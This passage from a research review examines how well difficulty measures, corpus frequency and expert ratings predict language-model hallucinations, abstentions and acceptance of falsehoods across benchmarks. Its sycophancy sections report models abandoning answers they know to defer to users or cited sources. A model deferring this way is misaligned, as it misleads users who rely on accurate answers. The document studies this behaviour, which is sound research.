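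They then tried to predict when GPT-4o would abstain. One predictor was its confidence in its original answer, taken from the probabilities it had assigned to the options. Another was the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. Difficulty predicted abstention very poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.019 (0 means no predictive value), even though it was measured on GPT-4o itself. Confidence did better, at 0.106, but still left most of the variation unexplained. Confidence was much better at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.90.

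Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by adding a pattern to its internal activations. At the lowest confidence, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions and got 59.2% of the rest right. At the highest, it abstained on 7.0% and got 53.7% of the rest right. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions. The questions were the same throughout, so their frequency in training text and any difficulty fitted to other models' answers were the same too.

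Models also differ greatly in how often they abstain without any such intervention. In *KGHaluBench*, which asks for short descriptions of entities from Wikidata, GPT-5 mini abstained on 49.7% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 0.3%. GPT-4.1's descriptions matched the entity more often (89% of the time, against 46%), but it also hallucinated on more questions (about 11%, against 4%). A difficulty measure that worked well for GPT-4.1 could easily fail for GPT-5 mini, because GPT-5 mini abstains on many questions it would otherwise get wrong.

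*KGHaluBench* also tests its own difficulty score, which combines an entity's popularity with how well models tend to know facts of each kind, such as an album's artist or its record label. The score had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the points models earned. This comes closer to a test on hallucinations than most of the evidence, but the points mix different outcomes. A response can earn up to three points for correct facts and an abstention earns one, so an abstention earns more than a hallucination and the same as a description with one correct fact out of three. The difficulty score isn't purely a measure of popularity either, because the researchers set its weights using answers from the same 34 models on which they tested it.

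### Human ratings and the overall ranking

We found no study in which experts rate short factual questions and researchers then check which ones make models hallucinate, or even which ones models get wrong. The closest evidence is the weak correlation between expert ratings and fitted difficulty on school science questions.

We also found no study that compares human ratings, fitted difficulty and corpus frequency on the same items. Comparing results across studies is a poor substitute because the models, questions and scoring rules all differ. For example, we can't tell which kind of count is better from a rank correlation of 0.55 for topics and an AUROC of 0.6 for single questions.

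For wrong answers to factual questions, a tentative ranking would be:

1. Fitted difficulty, from a varied pool of models that excludes the tested model's family. The case for it is partly theoretical, since the test on unseen models used other kinds of questions.
2. Counts of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. These have the best direct evidence on factual recall, and may overtake fitted difficulty on facts that every model in the pool gets wrong.
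3. Page views and counts of the subject or answer alone, which did worse than co-occurrence in *LMEnt*'s comparison.

Human ratings can't be ranked. Phrase counts are hard to rank because no study compared them with the other measures, but their AUROC of 0.6 suggests that they predict hallucination poorly.

There isn't enough evidence to rank the measures by how well they predict hallucination when abstentions are counted separately from wrong answers. The ranking could well stay the same for a model that almost always answers, such as GPT-4.1. For a model that often abstains, any of these measures would need to be combined with a measure of when it declines to answer.

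## Which measure best predicts that a model will accept a falsehood?

Models seem more likely to accept falsehoods about facts that rarely appear in their training text, so co-occurrence counts have some predictive value, but the relationship is weak. The way a test presents a falsehood often matters more than how obscure the fact is. Corpus frequency can't rank items about things that don't exist, because every count is zero. Nobody appears to have tested whether fitted difficulty or expert ratings predict which falsehoods a model will accept.

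### Three kinds of test

Tests of false acceptance can present a falsehood in three ways:

- A false claim comes before the question, as in "Dante was born in Rome. In what city was Dante born?"
- A false presupposition is part of the question, as in "How old was Dante when he left Rome, the city of his birth?"
- A non-existent thing is the subject of the question, such as a poem that Dante never wrote.

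To reject the false claim, a model needs some idea of where Dante was born. It can reject the invented poem only by recognising that it has never encountered such a work, since hardly any training passages list poems he didn't write. The false presupposition is awkward because the question asks for an age, but the right response is to correct the question.

A model may accept a falsehood because it doesn't know the truth, or because it defers to the user despite knowing it. Suppose a model accepts 80% of false claims about facts it doesn't know and 10% of those about facts it does know. If it knows 90% of famous facts and 20% of obscure ones, it will accept 17% of false claims about famous facts and 66% of those about obscure ones. Any reasonable measure of obscurity will therefore help predict which false claims the model accepts.

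Suppose a second model knows the same facts but accepts 75% of false claims about facts it knows. It will accept 76% of the false claims about famous facts and 79% of those about obscure ones, so the same measure barely predicts which claims it will accept. Difficulty measures are designed to predict what a model knows, and they can predict false acceptance only if the model usually rejects false claims about facts it knows.

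### False claims about rare facts

An early measurement, from 2024, comes from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. The researchers used 122 relations, such as a country and its capital. For each relation they took 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and wrote 600 sentences to put before the questions. Some sentences were plain statements, some were more assertive ("Definitely, the capital of..."), and some were negations. The researchers measured how far each sentence $c$ shifted the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers $a$ to a question $q$:

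$$\sum_a P(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{P(a \mid c, q)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

The result is zero if the sentence changes nothing. Averaging it over all the sentences gives the entity's susceptibility.

For Pythia-6.9B, susceptibility had a rank correlation of −0.23 with how often the entity and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the training text. Pairs that often appeared together nearly always had low susceptibility, while rare pairs ranged from low to high. Rarity therefore seems to make it possible, but not certain, that a prompt will change the answer. On open-ended questions, the model was significantly more susceptible for invented entities than for real ones in 73 of the 122 relations. This gap was absent in the smallest model and tended to widen with model size.

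Susceptibility measures how much a sentence shifts a model's answers, whether toward a true answer or a false one. If a model is evenly split between Florence and Rome, a sentence that makes it certain of either one scores 0.69. Susceptibility is also averaged over 600 sentences, only six of which mention any given entity, though those six tended to shift the answers more than the rest did. A score based only on false statements about the entity could have a quite different correlation with frequency.

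*LMEnt* tests this more directly. It gave its billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether the model continued with "Rome". The test used PopQA questions that at least one saved version of the model had answered correctly, with up to 50 false answers for each. Every false answer was of the same type as the true one and appeared alongside the subject in the training text.

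The most important factor was how often the subject and the true answer had appeared together in training. The model accepted the false answer most often when they had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, rather than 100 or more. It was also more likely to repeat a false answer that had rarely appeared with the subject than one that had often done so. This may be because a model that has often read about France and Rome together has learned how they are actually related, so it can more easily reject the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

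The first saved version of the model, after 10,000 training steps, accepted between 58% and 78% of the false answers. By about the end of its first pass through the data, the model had become much harder to mislead about strongly associated pairs. For weakly associated pairs, acceptance fell, rose partway back, and fell again by the end of training. A frequency count for the whole corpus doesn't reflect these changes.

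These results fit the idea that models resist false claims better when they have had more chance to learn the truth. But the model was small and had no training in conversation, so it was continuing a text rather than deferring to anyone. The comparison of 1 to 10 steps with 100 or more also doesn't show whether counts can rank rare facts against each other. The evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Memory vs. Context?*, most models were more likely to resist a false capital when the country's name was more frequent, but the largest model showed no such link.

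The wording of a claim can affect whether a model accepts it, even when the counts are the same. He and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B confirmed real marriages much more often when the more frequently mentioned spouse came first. Models could well accept false statements more often too when they start with a famous name, and a co-occurrence count would not detect this because it ignores order. Rejections also need careful interpretation, because a model that often rejects true statements will probably reject many false ones without knowing that they are false.

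### How sure the model was beforehand

A model's uncertainty may predict whether it will accept a falsehood better than how often the fact appears in text. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model picks the same option every time.

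They then let the model choose an answer, suggested a wrong option it had not yet seen, and asked it to decide between the two. These are the percentages of questions on which models switched to the suggestion:

| Subject | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Average of seven models, same answer every time | Average of seven models, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
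| Treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models usually accepted falsehoods more often when they had been unsure. The main exception was Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions, where it accepted them slightly less often when unsure, though it rarely accepted them at all.

Uncertainty can be a poor predictor for individual questions even when switch rates differ greatly between questions with consistent answers and questions with varied ones. GPT-5.4 switched on 7.1% of economics questions overall, which implies that its answers had varied on only about 10% of them. Sorting the questions into these two groups would predict its switches with an AUROC of about 0.61. For diagnosis, the AUROC would be 0.51, hardly better than chance. Even for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the switch rate rose from 7.0%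 for consistent answers to 77.2% for varied ones, the AUROC would be only about 0.66, because its answers varied on so few questions. Using the exact entropy should improve these figures somewhat.

Guo and colleagues call a switch "pure sycophancy" if the model had given the same answer every time, and they attribute the additional switching under uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. By that definition, about 70% of GPT-5.4's switches in economics came from questions it had answered consistently, compared with about 40% in business. Deference would then explain much of the switching even in a fairly resistant model.

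If a model has a 1% chance of choosing another option, there is a 60% chance that it will never do so in 50 attempts. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't show that it knows the truth. The switch rates include questions that the model had first answered wrongly and where both of the final choices were wrong, so in those cases it could only switch from one wrong answer to another.

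Models also accepted a false suggestion more often when it was the wrong option they had chosen most often in the repeated trials. This seems to conflict with the finding in *LMEnt* that false answers closely associated with the subject were harder to accept. But a name that often appears with the subject isn't necessarily a plausible answer. Rome appears with France in many texts, and few models would guess it as France's capital. Counting how often a false answer appears with the subject is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the model's own probability of giving that answer.

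No one has compared entropy with corpus frequency on these questions. Models are probably less consistent about rare facts. If so, frequency would predict acceptance partly because it reflects uncertainty. However, many of the questions also require reasoning, and a model can be unsure of a calculation even in a field that is very common in the corpus. In *LMEnt*, the facts that were easiest to replace with a false claim were those on which the model had alternated between right and wrong answers during training. That test covered only facts whose status had changed at least once, but it suggests that instability also helps predict acceptance in simple factual recall.

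### Models that defer on questions they can answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to rule out lack of knowledge as an explanation for why models accept falsehoods. They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly on its own. Then they added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible.

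The models often adopted the wrong answer, and how often depended heavily on the source of the claim. They followed an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user, and the user more often than a neutral third party. When the prompt included the source's past accuracy, the models adopted the wrong answer more often if that accuracy was higher. If the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

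To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some runs that only an independent grader would see the answer. This made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deferring to a user is partly the useful behavior of revising an answer in response to new information, taken too far.

Their other results support this connection. When half of the user's suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus was also much less willing to accept a justified correction from a reliable source. In two smaller open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. A model may therefore accept few falsehoods because it resists correction in general, and a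 test that contains only false claims can't distinguish this from good judgment.

A single correct answer is also fairly weak evidence of knowledge. A model that only slightly favours the right option will pass the filter, and Guo and colleagues found that models switch answers more often when they are uncertain, so some of the switches probably reflect partial ignorance. To isolate deference, an experiment would need questions that the model answers correctly many times in a row.

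The questions and wrong answers stayed the same when the source changed, so the obscurity of the facts can't explain the source's effect. A frequency count or a fitted difficulty gives a claim the same score whether it comes from a stranger or a textbook. These measures can rank false claims only when the test keeps the source and wording constant.

### Questions about things that don't exist

*PhantomBench* is by far the largest test of this kind, with 62,411 invented concepts. It recombines parts of real names to create concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry", "Octave of Florian" and "Delta Air train crash". It leaves out any name that appears in Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as possibly real, but excluding those concepts hardly changed the results.

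Of the 23 models tested, six received the full set. On average, those six treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of responses to questions about its existence, 22.0% for its date, 28.7% for its place and 33.4% for its meaning. Newer models showed the same general pattern. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6.3% of questions about existence and 41.6% of questions about meaning.

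Questions that presume existence therefore tend to produce more fabrication, but the presumption isn't the only factor. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 14.3% of existence questions about terms and just 0.9% of questions about their dates, even though asking for a date presumes that the term is real. A question about meaning lets a model construct an answer from the words in the name, while a date has to come from somewhere else. (The comparison covers only presumptions that something exists. It doesn't show how models respond to false presuppositions about real people or events, such as Dante's birth in Rome, or whether rarity makes those harder to notice.)

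All the invented concepts have a count of zero, so any link with frequency can only be found by comparing them with real concepts. The researchers selected rare concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma and common ones with at least 500. Abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (Pearson r = 0.78) than with abstention on common ones (r = 0.31). The researchers conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in studies of model behavior.

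These correlations are calculated across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. They show that if a model seldom abstains when asked for the date of an invented event, it also seldom abstains when asked for the date of a rare real one. They can't be used to tell which rare facts a model will get wrong or which invented ones it will accept. Also, an answer about a rare real thing may be correct, while any answer about an invented one is a fabrication.

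The difference between 0.78 and 0.31 may partly reflect why models abstained. With common concepts, they often declined because the question didn't apply, such as a request for the date of something that has none, rather than on the grounds that the concept might not exist. If abstention on common concepts also varied less across combinations, that alone would weaken the correlation.

Models seem slightly more likely to accept an invented name made of familiar parts than one that looks odd. For each invented concept, the researchers counted fabrications in 28 responses, from seven models and four question types. The models fabricated more about names to which a language model assigned a higher probability (ρ = 0.19) and about names that closely resembled the real name they came from (ρ = 0.21). Both correlations are weak but had the same direction in all seven models.

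A response that doesn't accept an invented thing can still contain a falsehood. The researchers read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them. For example, a response from Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that there had been a "Delta Air train crash" but then described a Delta plane grounded because of a derailment near Atlanta. A score for false acceptance doesn't count such errors, so it can't replace a measure of hallucination.

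### Are places of middling fame the riskiest?

Bang and colleagues appear to provide evidence against a simple link between rarity and false acceptance. In *HalluLens*, they invented businesses in real cities and events in real countries, and divided the places into three groups by how often their names appear in Google Books. The main text reports that false acceptance was lowest for the middle group, but the appendix reports that it was highest for that group.

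The explanation given both times fits only the second version. Models supposedly know too little about obscure places to answer and enough about famous ones to notice when something is made up, so they make mistakes most often about places in between. Hallucination can follow a similar pattern when a model abstains mainly on the most obscure facts. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the result isn't good evidence for either pattern.

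The design would limit the report's relevance even if the report were consistent. The frequency measures how often Google's collection of books mentions the real place, but the bookshop or disaster in the question has never appeared in any text. A model may know a lot about Hong Kong but nothing about its bookshops. The model's training text may also mention places in different proportions from Google's books.

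The type of invented thing made a much clearer difference. GPT-4o accepted 21.8% of invented medicines and 91.4% of invented bacteria. The Gemma models accepted no invented medicines, because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. A ranking that mixes types could therefore seem to predict acceptance only because it separates medicines from bacteria.

### Would fitted difficulty or expert ratings do better?

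Fitted difficulty is probably the best predictor of wrong answers to plain questions, and it should also help predict which false claims models will accept. If most models don't know a fact, they can't use it to reject a claim that contradicts it. But difficulties fitted to right answers may not predict this as well, because a model can know a fact and still accept a claim that contradicts it.

*PhantomBench* asked models what invented terms mean, and larger models sometimes fabricated answers more often than smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B did so 50.9% of the time, compared with 26.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. An IRT model fitted to plain factual questions would almost certainly give Llama 3.3 70B a higher ability score than Llama 3.1 8B, and so predict that it would fail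 less often. A single ability score can't represent a model that knows more but also accepts invented terms more often.

The same fact can also be replaced by many falsehoods, some much easier to reject than others. A model that can't recall where Dante was born may still reject Tokyo, because Dante is an Italian name, but accept Siena. The plain question has only one fitted difficulty, which can't reflect this difference. For an invented thing, there is no corresponding plain question and so no difficulty to use.

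A more promising approach would be to fit difficulties to whether models accept each claim, counting each correct rejection as a success. IRT doesn't require knowledge questions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have already applied it to safety tests. The items would need to include true claims as well, or a model that rejected everything would get the highest ability score. Analysts could then check how closely these difficulties match those from plain questions about the same facts. If the match were poor, a difficulty score for knowledge would be unsuitable for balancing a test of false acceptance.

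Expert ratings of obscurity would have the same weakness as frequency counts, since both describe the fact and not the falsehood. Experts could instead rate how believable each falsehood is, which no count measures directly, but such ratings may be hard to make consistent. For *PhantomBench*, two fluent English speakers rated how plausible 50 terms and 60 names looked. Their agreement was barely above chance on the terms (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better on the names (0.32). They weren't specialists in the fields the terms came from, and specialists might agree more. But specialists may also be poor judges of what misleads a model, because an invented term that looks absurd to a chemist can consist entirely of parts the model has seen thousands of times.

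## How does the choice of measure change conclusions about rare facts?

The same answers can show a model's accuracy falling sharply or barely declining on hard questions, depending on how the evaluator sorts the questions. Part of the difference is real, because the measures capture different things. The rest can come from circular sorting, noise, or how test makers chose the questions. The results also depend on what the evaluator scores. These choices explain much of the disagreement about whether larger models learn rare facts.

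### One set of answers, three curves

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 30% wrong. An evaluator sorts the questions into five equal groups, using a different measure each time. These error rates are invented:

| Questions sorted by | Easiest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest fifth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted difficulty | 2% | 8% | 22% | 48% | 70% | 0.84 |
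| Corpus frequency | 18% | 23% | 29% | 35% | 45% | 0.63 |
| Expert rating | 27% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 33% | 0.53 |

Every row averages 30%, because the answers are identical. (The AUROC figures treat questions in the same group as ties.)

The evaluator might report from the first row that the model is nearly perfect on easy facts and unreliable on hard ones. The second row suggests a moderate decline, with 2.5 times as many errors in the rarest fifth as in the most common fifth. Difficulty hardly seems to matter in the third row.

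The first conclusion is correct for questions that other models fail, but applying it to rare facts would be a mistake. The hardest fifth by fitted difficulty contains 140 wrong answers, while the rarest fifth contains 90. At least 50 of those 140 errors are therefore about facts outside the rarest fifth. Some may come from a famous wrong answer, confusing wording or a faulty answer key.

### Sorting questions by the answers themselves

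If the tested model's own answers went into the difficulty scores, the circularity that inflates AUROC also makes the curve for fitted difficulty too steep. Suppose ten models each have a 30% chance of getting any question wrong, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five equal groups by how many of the ten models got them wrong. Each model's expected error rates in the five groups are then about 11%, 21%, 30%, 38% and 50%.

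This curve is steeper than the invented frequency curve, and its slope comes entirely from luck. With 100 models, the curve would still run from about 24% to 36%. If the evaluator leaves the tested model out of the sorting, the curve is flat at 30%, as it should be.

Even without this mistake, fitted difficulty will usually give a steeper curve than frequency, because rarity is only one of the things it reflects.

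### How noise flattens a curve

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences, not random error. If the errors are random, noise reduces a correlation as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

When a measure has a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3, so the measure seems to explain 9% of the variance instead of 36%.

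Suppose one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.25. Averaging the ratings of four experts would raise the reliability to 0.57 and the observed correlation to 0.45. With 16 experts, the correlation would be 0.55. A nearly flat curve for expert ratings could therefore mean either that experts can't tell which questions are hard for models or that the evaluator asked too few experts.

Noise in frequency counts has the same effect. Suppose the invented frequency curve comes from perfect counts, and a faulty search then gives half of the questions random counts. The error rate would rise from 18% to 24% in the most common fifth and fall from 45% to 37.5% in the rarest fifth. Rarity would seem to matter much less, even though the model and the facts were the same.

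Within the long tail, Wikipedia page views hardly rank entities at all, so a curve based on them will probably look flat there even if the model does much worse on the very rarest facts.

An evaluator who knows the measure's reliability can correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of that reliability. But this corrects only for random errors. If a string search gives an obscure person a famous namesake's count, repeating the search will give the same wrong count, so the measure will look more reliable than it is.

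### Tests built from questions that models failed

Many test makers keep the questions that existing models get wrong, which can hide the effect of rarity. Suppose a test maker starts with equal numbers of questions about common and rare facts. One in ten questions of each kind is tricky, perhaps because there is a famous wrong answer, and models get these wrong 80% of the time. On the other questions, models are wrong 5% of the time for common facts and 50% of the time for rare ones.

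| Invented example | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| New model's error rate on all questions | 12.5% | 53% |
| New model's error rate on questions an older model failed | 53% | 55% |

The older and new models have the same chances of error and make their mistakes independently. Keeping only the questions the older model gets wrong removes almost all the plain questions about common facts, so 64% of the remaining questions about common facts are tricky. Questions about rare facts make up 81% of the resulting test, yet it shows almost no effect of rarity.

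*SimpleQA Verified* used this kind of selection to cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. It removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When several questions had the same source, it gave priority to one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

Removing ambiguous questions, fixing answers and accepting near misses on numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The last filtering step then lowered it to 55.6 by discarding 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question, so it had probably answered about 70 of the 73 correctly. The average score across models was about the same as on the original test because these changes cancelled out.

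The new set was significantly harder for GPT-4o (by 3.5 points), Claude Opus 4 (4.0) and Claude Sonnet 4 (4.4), but easier for o4-mini (by 2.9). GPT-4o was one of the three models used to select questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another. Questions chosen because a model failed them are likely to be unusually hard for that model and related models. The Gemini results fit this less well, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 1.4 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher.

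A question can also be hard by this standard without being obscure. FACTS Parametric, a test within *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users and keeps those that are hard for models and have answers supported by Wikipedia. A low score on such a test would show that models fail at things people want to know, but it wouldn't be evidence about how well they know rare facts.

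AA-Omniscience defines hard questions by what specialists know and what models get wrong. Neither standard involves counting how often a fact appears in text.

### Hard for which year's models?

Questions chosen to be hard can quickly become easier for models. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the top accuracy of 39%. In 2026, the researchers listed GPT-5.5 at 57% on the same version of the test, and they later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. The share of questions that the most accurate model did not answer correctly therefore fell from 61% to 33%.

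Claude Fable 5.2's 79% is on the harder October 2026 revision, so it probably understates the improvement.

Leaked questions don't seem to explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, although memorising the published answers should have raised the public scores.

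These gains show that newer models know far more of what the test covers. The test has no frequency counts, so it can't show how much of the improvement is on rare facts. An older finding that models fail most specialist questions is out of date, but models could still do worse on rarer facts.

The scoring rule matters as much as the date. AA-Omniscience's net score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

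At launch, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 with 79% accuracy, which means it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% or so are abstentions and partly correct answers. The test defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't fully correct. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, but its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

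The scores published with *SimpleQA Verified*, from September 2025, show a similar reversal:

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 35.5% |

Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth of 13 models on the first measure and second on the next. It ranks seventh on the test's headline score, which is the harmonic mean of the two.

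### Fewer facts or more false ones?

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave models the name of an entity and asked for everything they knew about it as a list of short statements, whereas most factual tests ask for one particular fact. They compared the statements with a collection of Wikipedia and web text. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the collection supports, and recall is the share of facts from the collection that the model's list covers.

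They sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity groups, based on how many statements Wikidata has about the entity:

| | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
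| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 covers far more of the reference facts for popular entities than for obscure ones, but its statements about obscure entities are almost as accurate. An evaluator would therefore find that obscurity has a large effect if they measured only recall, but little effect if they measured only precision.

When a model writes freely about a person, precision can be as high for obscure people as for famous ones even if recall is much lower, because precision counts only the statements the model generates. Suppose that a collection contains 100 facts about each of two people. The model generates 40 statements about the famous one, 32 of them correct, and ten about the obscure one, eight of them correct. Precision is 80% for both, but recall is 32% for the famous person and 8% for the obscure one. High precision doesn't mean that the model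 would answer correctly if someone asked for a particular fact about the obscure person, because that fact may be one it would otherwise have left out.

The instructions may also have widened the gap in recall, because they indicated that very popular subjects might need 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only five or ten. A model that followed this hint would list fewer facts about an obscure entity even if it could have listed more.

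Recall depends on a model's tendency to answer as well as its knowledge. In a separate experiment, raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. This increase in recall is almost as large as the gap in GPT-5.4's recall between the least and most popular groups. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect is an effect of safety training.

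The popularity groups are probably a noisy measure of obscurity too. He and colleagues found that the number of Wikidata statements was only weakly related to text frequency. Giordano and Razniewski also excluded entities with very short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so even their bottom group is fairly well documented. The noisy measure and the exclusions could each make the effect of obscurity look smaller than it is.

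The researchers conclude that popularity hardly affects Llama 4 Scout, but its recall was below 10% in every group. The model stated so few of the facts about popular entities that it couldn't do much worse on obscure ones.

### Do larger models fix the long tail?

Three sets of results seem to give different answers to this question. The first implies that models would have to become absurdly large, the second that size hardly helps with rare facts, and the third that the best models have already stored nearly all the facts tested:

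| | Kandpal and colleagues | *LMEnt* | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BLOOM, 0.56 to 176 billion parameters | 0.17 to 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters, and leading closed models |
| Meaning of "rare" | Fewer than 100 documents mention subject and answer | 1 to 100 passages mention subject and answer | Least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages |
| Outcome | Correct answer to a question | Correct completion of a sentence | Fact stored, and fact recalled |
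| Result | Slow, steady gain with size | Little gain with size | Far more facts stored by larger models |

Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions from Natural Questions against the logarithm of model size and drew a straight line that fits the points closely. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion ($10^{18}$) parameters to match the accuracy of a strong trained system or of people. The paper's introduction mentions a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer.

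Such an estimate is very sensitive to the slope, meaning the accuracy gained for each tenfold increase in model size. If a model needs another 40 percentage points and gains six per tenfold increase, it must become about 4.6 million times larger. If it gains ten, it must become 10,000 times larger. BLOOM's model sizes span about two and a half factors of ten, and the six-point case extrapolates almost seven factors of ten beyond them.

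The target was also demanding because the trained system looked up documents and the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. A model answering from memory could know a great deal about rare facts and still fall short of both. The line describes what happens if developers make BLOOM larger without improving its training, which isn't how later models were built.

*LMEnt* finds that size helps mainly with frequent facts, but it covers a much narrower range of model sizes, with the largest only about six times the size of the smallest. None of these models answered more than 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, so most of them were probably too weak on rare facts for a modest improvement to show.

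The *LMEnt* models were also trained only on Wikipedia. OLMo-2-1B, which is about the same size as the largest of them, was trained on far more text from more varied sources and answered 13.9% of the questions correctly. *LMEnt* attributes the gap mostly to rare facts. More text seems to have helped with rare facts without a larger model, though OLMo-2-1B may simply have seen those facts more often.

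The counts in these two studies aren't equivalent either. *LMEnt* counts passages in 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, whereas the English part of BLOOM's training text is 490 gigabytes, or very roughly 120 billion tokens. Relative to the amount of text, a fact with 100 mentions is therefore about 30 times rarer in BLOOM's corpus. The absolute count may matter more for learning, but facts with the same label in both studies aren't necessarily the same kind of fact.

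If Calderon and colleagues had measured only correct answers, the Gemma 3 models could have seemed to improve slowly with size, even though the larger ones stored far more facts. Recall doesn't necessarily improve as fast as storage, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as the models got larger.

With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 79% of all the facts from the least-viewed pages. This is strong evidence against the idea that models need a quintillion parameters to answer most questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. It is much weaker evidence against the same idea for facts that appear in only a few documents, because even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page may have many copies online, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training.

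Differences in model size and training probably explain most of the conflict between *LMEnt* and the results for leading models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, so the tests of leading models would also have missed most of the improvement in larger models if they had stopped at that size. Whether a study measures storage or recall explains another part, since Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts but recalled only about 60% without thinking. The measure of rarity also matters, but its effect is unknown without document counts for the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test.

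The conclusion also depends on whether the evaluator scores precision or recall. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, larger Claude models had higher recall than smaller ones but roughly the same precision. GPT-5 Nano had higher precision than the much stronger GPT-5.4 (92.8% against 84.4%) because it stated very little. It covered 8.9% of the reference facts, while GPT-5.4 covered 26.4%. Across ten open-weight models, a score combining precision and recall correlated at 0.81 with the logarithm of model size. Size was not the only factor, since Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored lower than Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

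It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from model size, because most developers of the leading models don't disclose it. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy on AA-Omniscience might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. That is plausible, but GPT-5 matched Grok 4's accuracy, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's size. A fair test would vary size while keeping the training text fixed, as *LMEnt* does, but it would need models large enough to learn a substantial share of the rare facts.

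## How can the measures be combined and tested on a new evaluation?

Counts, expert ratings and popularity figures can go into one IRT model as predictors of difficulty, and language models' answers can then correct the predicted difficulty of each item. An evaluator can decide which measures to keep by checking how much each one improves predictions for new items and new model families. Researchers have built models like this for coding tasks and general question sets.

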